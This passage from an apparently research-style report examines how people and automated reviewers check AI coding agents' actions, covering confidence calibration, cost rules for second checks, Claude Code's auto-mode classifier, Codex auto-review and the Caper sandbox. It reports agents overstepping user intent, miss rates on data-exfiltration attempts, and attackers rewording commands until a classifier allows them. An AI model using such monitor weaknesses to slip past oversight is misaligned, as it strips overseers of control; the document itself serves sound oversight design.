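| Show exact details, the user's restriction and the agent's earlier steps | Yes | Fewer wrong approvals, but slower decisions |
| Link the same facts into a statement of consequences | Yes | Faster decisions, but an uncertain effect on wrong approvals |
| Mark missing evidence and link claims to records | Only as part of the linked screen | No separate result |
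| Show whether the user can undo the action | No | Users say they care about it |
| Have people decide before they see the proposal | No | Less reliance on wrong advice about meals |
| Require a written reason | No | Fewer flawed writing suggestions accepted |
| Ask about the assumptions behind a plan | No | Conflicting results for writing plans |
| Pause when trust is high | No | Better decisions with AI advice |
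| Ask for evidence that would expose a fault | No | Indirect support from the coding experiment |

### Signs that a screen is failing

A new screen can appear to work because people refuse everything that looks unusual. A tester can check for this by planting harmless actions that look odd and counting the refusals. Giving the same stock reason each time is another warning sign. In the writing experiment, some students rejected every flawed suggestion with the words "Not really necessary". They may have judged each one carefully or barely read them.

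Faster clicking can mean that people have stopped reading, especially once they are used to harmless prompts. Students who accepted all eight suggestions took less than half as long as the others, even when they had to write reasons. But people also decided faster with the linked screen than with the log, and made no more mistakes. Falling decision times are a reason to plant more test actions, and are a sign of failure if people also catch fewer of the bad ones.

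A new screen may make approvers more confident without making them more accurate, and this is easy to miss because they will probably say they like the screen. The tester should therefore look at confidence in wrong approvals separately. Suppose people approve 20 of 50 planted bad actions with the old screen, at an average confidence of 70%, and 18 of 50 with the new one, at 90%. The drop from 20 to 18 could easily be chance, but the rise in confidence could do real harm. If the firm rechecks only approvals below 80% confidence, most of the remaining mistakes may now go unchecked.

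## How to choose which sure approvals get a second check

Few firms can check every approval twice. Most mistakes are in approvals that people felt sure about, so rechecking only the doubtful ones would leave those mistakes unchecked.

In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, only nine of the 43 handovers with a silent defect had a confidence rating of 1 to 3. A rule that sent handovers with those ratings to a second reviewer would have reached 21% of the missed defects. A reviewer who repaired silent defects as often as the participants did would have fixed only three or four of the nine.

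Reviewing approvals rated 4 as well would cover more defects, but most sound work also got a 4 or a 5, so the reviewer would have far more to read. Approvers might learn that low ratings cause delays and start giving higher ones. People with doubts should still be able to ask for help, but a firm also needs other ways to choose which approvals to check.

### When a check is worth its cost

A second check is worth making when the loss it is expected to prevent exceeds what it is expected to cost:

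*q* × *s* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *q*) × *f* × *k*

- *q* is the chance that the approval is wrong.
- *s* is the chance that the check catches a wrong approval.
- *L* is the loss if the bad action runs.
- *c* is the cost of the check, including any delay.
- *f* is the chance that the check stops a good action.
- *k* is the cost of such a needless stop.

Suppose 2% of sure approvals to delete a folder are wrong. Having a colleague check the folder first would take $2 worth of time. The check would catch 70% of the mistakes but also stop 5% of good deletions, at a cost of $4 each. Now consider two such deletions. The first is permanent, and the owner would pay $5,000 to recover the family photographs in the folder. The second moves the folder to a recycle bin, and restoring it would take $20 worth of time.

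| | Permanent deletion | Recoverable deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss prevented | 0.02 × 0.7 × $5,000 = $70 | 0.02 × 0.7 × $20 = $0.28 |
| Expected cost | $2 + 0.98 × 0.05 × $4 = $2.20 | $2.20 |
| Worth checking? | Yes | No |

The figures are invented, but the result for the permanent deletion would hold even if the $70 were 30 times too high. Checking that deletion pays for itself if at least one such approval in 1,600 is wrong, so even a well-calibrated approver who is 99.9% sure should get a second check. The recoverable deletion is worth checking only if about 15% or more of such approvals are wrong.

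*Act or Escalate?* (2026) derives a simpler rule for an AI agent that can either act or hand a decision to a person. It assumes that the person is always right (*s* = 1 and *f* = 0), so the agent should ask whenever its confidence is below 1 − *c*/*L*, which is 99.96% for the permanent deletion and 90% for the recoverable one. Applied to an approver's stated confidence, this rule would never trigger a check for someone who always says 100%. The value of *q* should therefore come from audits or planted actions, not from the approver's stated confidence.

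The model in *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) also allows for an unreliable reviewer, but the reviewer's decision replaces the original one. Someone who is 98% sure would therefore never consult a reviewer who is right 95% of the time, however large the possible loss. But if the second check can only stop an action, a reviewer who makes more mistakes than the approver can still be worth having, as long as the reviewer catches some of the approver's mistakes and doesn't stop too many good actions.

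A reviewer's catch rate also depends on their workload. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who becomes less reliable with each case, so the best threshold for sending cases depends on how many the reviewer has already had. If a heavier load halved the colleague's catch rate to 35%, the smallest loss worth a check would rise from about $160 to about $310. A team with limited time should start with the approvals where a check is expected to save the most.

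### Triggers other than doubt

Severity and reversibility affect the size of the loss. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) treats reversibility as the most important of five criteria for deciding how far to automate an action, because the only loss from a reversible mistake is the effort of undoing it. Hsu and colleagues grade twelve classes of action partly by reversibility. They class an internal case note as reversible, a message to a customer as hard to reverse, and a payment as irreversible. A firm could send every irreversible action for a second check.

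Requiring a second check for actions that can't be undone makes sense, but no experiment has measured how many wrong approvals would get one. The rule also fails when someone misjudges which actions can be undone. Claude Code's automated reviewer skips edits to files inside the user's project because version control keeps earlier versions and can usually restore them. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an earlier version of the reviewer on deliberately ambiguous requests. Of the agent's actions that changed something, 36.8% were edits to project files, and more than half of those edits were unsafe.

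The best evidence is for rechecking approvals that an independent reviewer disagrees with. In Anthropic's test with 1,053 testers, people approved 910 dangerous commands, and its automated reviewer blocked 800 of them when given the same commands. Rechecking every such disagreement would have covered 88% of the wrong approvals. This isn't directly comparable with the 21% for doubt, since the commands were plainly dangerous and the coding defects were well hidden. But it shows that a disagreement can expose a mistake the approver hadn't thought to report.

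Unusually fast approval is a plausible trigger for a second check, but nobody seems to have tested it. In the coding experiment, people spent about half as long on tasks where they missed a silent defect as on those where they found it. Dissanayake and colleagues found that the link between time and success remained strong after they allowed for the round and the order of the tasks. In the line-up experiments, however, fast rejections were about as accurate as slow ones. Experienced approvers can also answer familiar prompts quickly and correctly, so it makes more sense to compare the time an approval takes with the same person's usual time for similar prompts. Anyone who knows about the trigger can avoid it by waiting before they click.

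Randomly auditing 5% of sure approvals catches about 5% of the wrong ones. The selection doesn't depend on how confident or slow the approver was, so random auditing is the only trigger here that requires no theory of where mistakes occur. It is mainly useful for estimating *q* and finding kinds of mistake that the other triggers miss. An audit after the action has run can't prevent the harm, and finding no mistakes is weak evidence unless the firm has audited hundreds of approvals. There seem to be no published results from random audits of people's approvals of agents' actions.

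| Trigger | Share of wrong approvals reached | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | 9 of 43 (21%) | Results from ordinary work |
| Irreversible action | Not measured | Any test of the trigger |
| Disagreement with an automated reviewer | 800 of 910 (88%) | A test with subtle mistakes |
| Fast approval | Not measured | Any test of the trigger |
| Random audit | Equal to the share sampled | Published audit results |

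### How Claude Code's automated reviewer works

An automated reviewer costs far less than a colleague, so a firm can use one on many more actions. In Claude Code's auto mode, the reviewer is a language model that Anthropic calls a classifier. Tools that only read or search run without review, and so do most edits to project files and any actions the user has specifically allowed in advance. The classifier reviews the rest, including shell commands and requests to outside services.

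The classifier works in two stages. A quick filter first decides whether to block an action, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, the model reasons through the same material before deciding. That material consists of the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to allow something, and removes the contents of files and web pages because they may contain planted instructions.

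Anthropic tested this design on 10,000 actions from its employees' work. The quick filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the full process blocked 0.4%. The full process missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside, and 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for cases like these could be from about 9% to 30%.

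In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent to it. For example, a user might ask an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) without intending it to overwrite the project's shared history. A person can make the same mistake by approving a command because it seems to follow from their request.

Ambiguous requests caused far more errors. In a stress test by Ji and colleagues, auto mode missed 81.0% of unsafe actions overall and 70.3% of those the classifier reviewed. The classifier also blocked 31.9% of the safe actions it reviewed. The researchers had chosen requests in which permitted and forbidden targets were easy to confuse, so these rates don't describe ordinary work. Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier, whose miss rate on artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7% after a trial with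 the safety company Apollo Research.

These differences in error rates can change whether a check is worthwhile. Suppose an automated check costs one cent and a needless stop still costs $4. With a 17% miss rate and a 0.4% false alarm rate, the check is worthwhile even for the recoverable deletion, since it prevents an expected loss of 33 cents for about three cents. With the rates from the stress test, it prevents only 12 cents of expected loss and costs $1.26, almost all of it from needless stops. The check is then no longer worthwhile for the recoverable deletion, though it still would be for the permanent one.

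When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. Claude Code's documentation says that an action also doesn't run if the classifier returns no verdict. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, so people get prompts when the agent has repeatedly proposed actions the classifier flagged as dangerous. Someone who hasn't had a prompt for hours may read these more carefully, but Anthropic hasn't reported how often people refuse them.

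*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex runs most actions inside a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what they can affect, and a separate agent reviews only those that need to go outside it. In an illustrative set of 10,000 actions, the reviewer considered 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer route in four of those cases and asked the user in the other three. The reviewer denied 90.3% of artificial examples of overeager actions, but OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead it.

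### Running the command before deciding

If a command's effects depend on another file, a reviewer who reads only the command can't know what it will do. For example, "make clean" runs whatever instructions a project's Makefile gives for "clean", which might delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces Caper, a system built to deal with this problem.

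Caper saves a copy of the agent's working environment, then disconnects the original from the network and runs the command in it. It records which files changed, whether the command read passwords or other secrets, and what it tried to send. A language model then compares a short report of these effects with the user's task. If the model approves, the changes stay; otherwise, Caper restores the saved copy and tells the agent why.

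The researchers used 682 tasks in which a reasonable-looking request could lead to harm, and another 102 in which a tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each of these 102 tasks had a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool.

| | Harm in the 682 tasks | Harm in the 102 hidden-tool tasks | Safe versions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% | Not applicable |
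| Claude Code's auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Only observed effects reduced both harm and the blocking of safe versions, so greater suspicion can't explain the result. Caper's reviewer blocked 61.8% of the safe versions without the report of effects. It blocked the same share when a model predicted the effects, although harm fell to 3.9%.

The comparison with auto mode is limited because Wu and colleagues ran auto mode with a classifier model from OpenAI instead of Anthropic's own, and designed the hidden-tool tasks to test the weakness that Caper addresses. Caper covers only shell commands, and an attacker could write a tool that stays harmless until it runs outside the sandbox. Caper also can't undo effects outside the sandbox, so it blocks network access during the trial run. Emails and payments therefore still need a check before they are sent.

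### What a person adds to an automated reviewer

Anthropic reports that, in its test, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands and people refused 143, including six that the classifier allowed. A person and the classifier together would therefore catch 943.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
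| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The classifier alone caught 937 of 1,053 commands (89.0%), and the person alone caught 13.6%. If either could stop a command, they would have caught 943 (89.6%), which is 0.6 percentage points more than the classifier alone.

People did worst where their review mattered most, on the commands the classifier allowed. They refused 5.2% of these, compared with 14.6% of the commands it blocked, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it allowed instead of six, and the two together would have caught 90.5% of all the commands. Some commands probably looked harmless, so both people and the classifier missed them.

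The value of *s* in the decision rule should therefore be the catch rate among actions that the earlier reviewer allowed. For a person who checks after the classifier, that is about 5% in this test, not 14%. Suppose the classifier catches 88% of the wrong approvals in the permanent-deletion example, which leaves about 0.25% of the remaining approvals wrong. A colleague who caught 5% of those errors would prevent an expected loss of 64 cents, less than the $2.20 the check costs. A colleague who opened the folder and caught 70% would prevent $8.60. Adding a person after an automated reviewer can therefore be worthwhile, but not if they just click through another prompt.

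People in general may add more than 0.6 points, because the testers had no projects of their own at risk and answered every prompt instead of a few selected ones. People in the experiment with everyday tasks blocked about 60% of overreaching actions. If reviewers caught that share of the 116 commands, joint detection would be about 95.5%, although the commands that the classifier missed may be harder than average. Anthropic doesn't report how often people or the classifier stopped harmless commands in these sessions, so we can't tell how many needless stops each combination would cause.

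Nor does it show that the person and the classifier would fail independently on a real attack. Both mainly judge the text of a command and may not know what a script does. An attacker can keep changing a command until the classifier allows it, and a person will probably approve that version too. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends measuring how independent an automated checker is of the agent it checks, and the same precaution makes sense for a person and a classifier. A firm can do this by giving both the same planted actions and counting how many they both approve. If they both approve many, the firm will gain more from new evidence, such as a trial run in a sandbox, than from another reader.

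### When to ask for confirmation

The timing of a check also matters, because an agent may build on an early mistake. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026, first released in October 2025) presents a model that calculates when an agent should pause so that a person can confirm its work. It weighs the time spent on each confirmation against the time needed to find a mistake, correct it and redo the later steps. The model works backwards from the end of the task and chooses the pauses that minimise the person's expected time.

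In one example, five steps have a 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85% chance of being right, and confirming, inspecting and redoing a step all take equally long. Once the person has confirmed the first step, the agent should pause after the second and third, then run the last two without a pause between them. The agent should pause more often when steps are less reliable.

The researchers tested the schedule with 48 people who supervised simulated agents that shopped, edited images or played a cooking game. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with the scheduled pauses and 265 seconds when people checked only at the end, and 81% of participants preferred the pauses. The pauses helped mainly when a mistake came early, cutting task time by about 29%, but they lengthened tasks by 4.5% when the mistake came late.

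Zhou and colleagues' model counts only time, so it treats a permanent deletion like any other step that takes equally long to redo. It also assumes that whatever a person confirms is correct, but in the researchers' preliminary study, people failed to identify the mistake in five of 40 trials. In the shopping task, each of eight steps had an 87.5% chance of being right, so the chance that the whole sequence was right was 34%. If a person caught 80% of faulty sequences, 28% of those they confirmed would still contain a mistake, whereas the model assumes none would. The model is useful for deciding when to interrupt people, but it should lower the estimated chance of a mistake after a confirmation rather than set it to zero.

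### Two-person rules

The law requires a second person to check some decisions, however sure the first one is. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, on human oversight of high-risk AI systems, requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias. When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, the article also prohibits acting on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The EU or a member state can exempt law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where it considers this requirement disproportionate.

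These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The earlier date applies to remote biometric identification. The two-person rule doesn't cover agents that delete files or pay invoices, so for most agents, the firm can choose whether to require two approvers.

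A second check catches more bad actions when the two people judge separately. If each misses half of all bad actions and their mistakes are unrelated, they will both approve 25 of every 100 bad actions. If the second person follows the first, they will both approve 50, and the firm will have paid for a second check that catches nothing more. Each person may also look less carefully because they expect the other to catch any problem.

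The second person shouldn't know the first one's decision, so that their judgements stay separate, and should examine different evidence where possible. For the folder of photographs, one person could compare the command with the owner's request while the other opens the files. None of the experiments on people checking agents compared one approver with two, so a firm that adopts this rule should test it by including deliberately bad actions among those both people review and counting how often the second person catches one the first approved.

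## How to give approvers feedback on their confidence

A second check can stop a bad action, but the person who approved it will be just as confident next time unless they hear about the mistake. Some professionals' confidence does match their record. In experiments, though, feedback has mostly made people better at the task and has rarely made them less confident when they are wrong.

### Well-calibrated experts

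Plous reports that expert bridge players, professional oddsmakers and forecasters at the US National Weather Service show little or no overconfidence. The forecasters' rain predictions were almost perfectly calibrated, whereas physicians judging whether patients had pneumonia were far too confident.

The evidence on bridge players comes from Keren (1987). Bridge players and weather forecasters both make many similar judgements and soon get a clear answer to each. In bridge, one player undertakes to win a certain number of rounds, and everyone at the table sees whether they managed it, while forecasters see whether it rained.

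Those conditions aren't always enough. Krawczyk and Wilamowski (2022), in *Calibration and incentives*, repeated Keren's task with 190 amateurs at tournaments in Warsaw, who made 2,318 forecasts. Contracts that players thought certain or almost certain to succeed did so only about 75% of the time, while those they thought impossible or very unlikely to succeed did so about 40% of the time. Random error would produce errors in both directions, so these players may have been poor at telling good contracts from bad ones rather than too hopeful in general.

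In *Unskilled and optimistic* (2013), competitive bridge players predicted their results before each session and learned afterwards how they had done. They remembered their past performance without bias, but their predictions were still overconfident, so remembering a record accurately evidently doesn't ensure that people use it well when they predict.

### What approvers learn from ordinary work

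Approvers make many similar judgements but seldom learn how they turned out. It may be months before anyone misses a deleted folder, and if the approver refuses a deletion, nobody finds out whether it would have done any harm. Staal, Katarya and colleagues (2023) point out in *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration* that clinicians who hear nothing about a diagnosis often assume it was right. Approvers may well assume the same about their decisions.

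Even with prompt feedback on every approval, approvers would see too few bad actions in ordinary work to learn which signs should worry them. The approver who allowed 1,000 deletions, ten of them bad, would mostly learn that their 99% confidence was justified. Weather forecasters don't have this difficulty in most places, because wet and dry days are both common.

### Feedback for doctors in training

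Staal and colleagues tested feedback on medical interns, 116 of whom completed the experiment. The interns first diagnosed 20 chest X-rays, choosing from five possible answers and rating their confidence from 0 to 10. One group got no feedback, another learned whether each diagnosis was right, and a third also got an explanation of how to identify the correct diagnosis. All three groups then diagnosed ten new X-rays without feedback.

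The researchers measured calibration with R², which shows how closely confidence and accuracy rise and fall together, from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect one).

| Results on the ten new X-rays | No feedback | Right or wrong | Right or wrong, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49% | 65% | 68% |
| Average confidence | 5.74 | 6.38 | 6.39 |
| R², all cases | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| R², easy cases | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
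| R², difficult cases | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Feedback strengthened the relationship on easy cases but not on difficult ones. However, only two of the new X-rays were difficult, too few to show that feedback can't help with difficult cases.

If a rating of 5.74 means 57%, the interns who got no feedback were overconfident by about eight percentage points, while the two groups that got feedback were slightly underconfident. The groups that got feedback had higher average confidence, so their overconfidence disappeared because they had become better at reading X-rays, not because they had become less sure. Staal and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the interns also became better at judging themselves.

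Feedback can also make people doubt good judgements. In *Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy* (Kuhn, van den Berg and colleagues, 2021), 69 trainee general practitioners diagnosed 12 written cases and were right a little over 40% of the time. After each case, half of the trainees saw the correct diagnosis next to their own. All of them rated their confidence from 1 to 9.

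| Average confidence | No feedback | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 6.49 | 5.90 |
| Wrong diagnoses | 5.30 | 5.11 |
| Difference | 1.19 | 0.79 |

Feedback didn't significantly improve calibration overall. Trainees who got feedback were significantly more underconfident about their correct diagnoses than those who didn't, and about as overconfident about their wrong ones. Kuhn and colleagues suggest that the trainees became more cautious about every case because they saw their mistakes. The researchers separated correct from wrong diagnoses only after seeing the main result, so the finding needs confirmation.

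An approver who reacted like this would query or refuse more harmless deletions without becoming any warier of deleting the folder of family photographs. A firm that tracked only average overconfidence might still think its feedback was working. The trainees' average was lower with feedback (0.15 versus 0.22, where 1 is the maximum), although the difference was not statistically significant.

Kuhn and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier study by Nederhand and colleagues, in which feedback did improve calibration on easy cases. They suggest that people in that study may just have learned that they were usually right and given high ratings from then on. If so, they were doing much the same as the approver who says 99% every time.

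### Better checking, but the same confidence

Dissanayake and colleagues' study of 36 people working with a coding agent is the closest to an approver's situation. Participants did six tasks in two rounds of three and saw their results after the first round. They repaired 10 of 36 silent defects (27.8%) in the first round and 18 of 35 (51.4%) in the second. Their average confidence on these tasks hardly changed, going from 4.17 out of 5 to 4.09.

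Participants remained quite sure of faulty code even after learning that some of their earlier work had failed. When they missed a defect, their average confidence was 4.12 in the first round and 3.94 in the second, compared with 4.30 and 4.22 when they repaired one.

Participants' checks improved more than their confidence did. In both rounds, they made some check of their own on about nine in ten of these tasks. In the first round, 15 attempts produced evidence of the defect, and participants recognised the defect in 11 of them. In the second, 20 attempts did, and participants recognised it in 19. One participant had expected to pass all three tasks in the first round. After failing one, they suspected that "there might be a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly.

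Feedback may not have caused the improvement, because every participant received it. By the second round, they had also practised with the agent and the editor on three tasks. Each person did the three kinds of task in the same order in both rounds, so some may have guessed when to expect a hidden defect.

Practice is a more plausible alternative explanation for the improvement than task difficulty. The tasks differed greatly in difficulty, but the researchers varied which set came first, and the improvement remained statistically significant after they adjusted for differences between tasks. A comparison group that did not see its first-round results before starting the second round would have helped separate the effects of practice and feedback.

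### How long a failure keeps people alert

In the same study, participants repaired 50% of silent defects when the previous task had an obvious defect, but only 9% when a task with correct code came between the two. The difference remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty.

The 9% figure comes from 11 attempts by six people, too few to show that one success is enough to eliminate people's caution. Even if the attempts were independent, the figure's 95% confidence interval would run from almost zero to about 41%.

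The 9% repair rate is also hard to explain by fading caution alone. Participants repaired about 39% of silent defects that came before the obvious one in a round. If their extra caution had worn off, the rate should have returned to roughly that level. Either a success after a failure makes people unusually trusting, or chance made the drop look larger than it was.

If the effect fades this quickly, a warning after a mistake will help with only the next prompt or two. An approver who answers 100 prompts a day would need something that lasts longer, such as knowing which evidence to look for. A longer-lasting effect may be possible, since the improvement between rounds wasn't limited to the first task after participants saw their results.

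### Three ways to adjust confidence

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, compared three methods of bringing people's confidence closer to their accuracy. They asked 241 people to predict from personal details whether someone had a high income. Each person made ten predictions as practice and then 20 under one of four conditions:

- **Considering the opposite.** Before rating their confidence, people named details that pointed to the other answer and gave the likeliest reason they might be wrong.
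- **Betting.** People could bet up to ten coins on each prediction, with 200 coins worth $1.
- **Seeing their own record.** People first made 20 extra predictions and learned after each one whether they had been right, overconfident or underconfident. They then saw a chart of their accuracy at each level of confidence.
- **No help.** A control group simply made its predictions and rated its confidence.

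Considering the opposite and seeing one's record both reduced the average size of the gap between confidence and accuracy, but betting did not. All three methods made people's predictions more accurate, perhaps by encouraging more thought. The group that saw its record had also practised on 20 extra cases, so practice may explain some of its improvement.

None of the methods significantly reduced the share of predictions that people got wrong while highly confident, which is the mistake that matters most when an approver is sure. People who considered the opposite also found the task more complex and mentally demanding. The control group had the worst calibration, yet its members were more satisfied that their confidence was appropriate than people in the two groups whose calibration improved. So a firm can't find out which approvers need feedback by asking them whether they know when they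 are right.

No one could lose more than five cents on a bet, so larger stakes might have worked better, but other evidence gives little reason to expect that. In the Warsaw tournaments, Krawczyk and Wilamowski offered some players prizes that depended on the accuracy of their forecasts, and the prizes made no difference. People who are sincerely sure of a wrong answer will also bet on it willingly. Plous describes a version of the 1977 experiments in which 13 of 19 people agreed to bet on answers they had rated at 50 to 1 or better, and 12% of those answers were wrong.

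Ma and colleagues then tested whether seeing their own record helps people who work with an AI adviser. Each of the 117 participants made a prediction, saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence, and then made a final choice. The AI was right 75% of the time. Compared with the control group, people who had seen their own record rejected correct advice less often but accepted wrong advice about as often.

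They were also more likely to follow whichever was more confident, themselves or the AI. That helped when the AI's confidence was a good guide to whether it was right, but when it was misleading, people who had seen their record made more errors than the control group. This is worrying for approvals because an agent may describe a harmful deletion with complete confidence, and lowering the approver's confidence could then make them defer to the agent.

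### Shaping confidence case by case

A more ambitious idea is to raise or lower a person's confidence in each decision as needed. In *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Takayanagi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025) asked 121 people to read short company reports and predict whether share prices would rise or fall. Participants then saw an AI prediction and could change their own.

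| When the AI disagreed | Less confident people followed it | More confident people followed it |
|---|---|---|
| The AI was right | 41.2% | 27.9% |
| The AI was wrong | 43.2% | 20.9% |

Takayanagi and colleagues calculate that lowering participants' confidence when the AI is right would increase the use of good advice by 47.6%, and that raising it when the AI is wrong would cut the use of bad advice by 51.6%. They compared decisions made with high and low confidence but did not experimentally change participants' confidence, and their calculation assumes perfect control over it.

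This method would also require software that can detect whether the AI was right. A firm with such software could use it to block an agent's bad actions directly, without trying to change the approver's confidence.

Other parts of the study are more useful for approvals. Simple models correctly predicted whether a person's confidence would be high or low about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People were also more confident when a report had a positive or negative tone than when it gave the same facts neutrally. The researchers see tone as a possible way to adjust confidence, but an agent's cheerful description of a command might also make an approver more confident. That is a reason to word approval prompts neutrally, although nobody has tested this with approvers.

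### Feedback from planted actions

Planted actions can give approvers the prompt, clear feedback that their ordinary work lacks. Airports have long done something similar with threat image projection, which inserts pictures of guns, knives and bombs into X-ray images of passengers' bags. Airports typically do this to 1% to 4% of bags, according to *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025). The screener sees a message after finding an inserted item, after missing one, and after raising an alarm when nothing had been inserted, according to *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005).

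Buser and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million inserted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Screeners who found more of the inserted items were also more likely to catch real prohibited items that testers tried to smuggle through, so the inserted images measure a skill that screeners need at work. But the study had no comparison group of screeners who didn't see inserted images, so it can't show how much the feedback improves detection. The system also records only hits and misses, so it provides no evidence about screeners' confidence.

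About 100 inserted images per screener gave a reasonably reliable score, provided the images weren't too easy. The airport inserted items into 2.9% of bags. At that rate, an approver who answers 100 prompts a day would see about three planted actions a day and reach 100 in around seven weeks. Decisions that affect individuals, such as compulsory training, need more reliable scores and therefore more planted actions.

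Airports have found it hard to make every inserted item look real. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, note that screeners sometimes recognise inserted items because they look artificial. For instance, a bomb may seem to pass through the heel of a shoe or lie at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. About one image in six had such a flaw, but the effect on scores was small. The researchers estimate that screeners would have missed 12.8% of inserted items instead of 11.7% if none had been oddly aligned. For an agent, the equivalent flaw might be a planted command that mentions a folder unrelated to the task.

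The feedback also takes time. After finding an inserted item, a screener has to examine the same bag again without it. Likewise, an approver who refuses a planted action still has to judge the real request it replaced. If each planted action takes an extra minute, three a day would add about an hour a month to an approver's work.

The loss of trust is harder to estimate. Approvers who discover hidden tests may feel that their employer is trying to catch them making mistakes, and those who know about the tests may assume that a real bad action is just another test. The screeners in the study by Buser and colleagues knew they were being monitored, and a firm should tell its approvers about the tests too. It should also treat every refused action as real until someone has checked, so that nobody has to guess which prompts are tests.

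Feedback after a planted action should explain which evidence would have exposed it, so that approvers know what to look for next time. A periodic summary could then report their confidence. It might read, "You approved 8 of 20 planted bad actions and were 94% sure of them on average. You were 95% sure of the harmless actions you approved." This would show approvers that they need to open the folder even when they feel sure. Including the harmless actions also lets the firm see whether approvers have started to doubt everything, as the trainee doctors may have done.

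Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores, and the European Union requires extra training for those who score below a threshold. Similar incentives might encourage approvers to catch more planted actions, but a firm shouldn't tie them to stated confidence. Approvers who lose pay for being sure and wrong can protect themselves by never saying they are sure.
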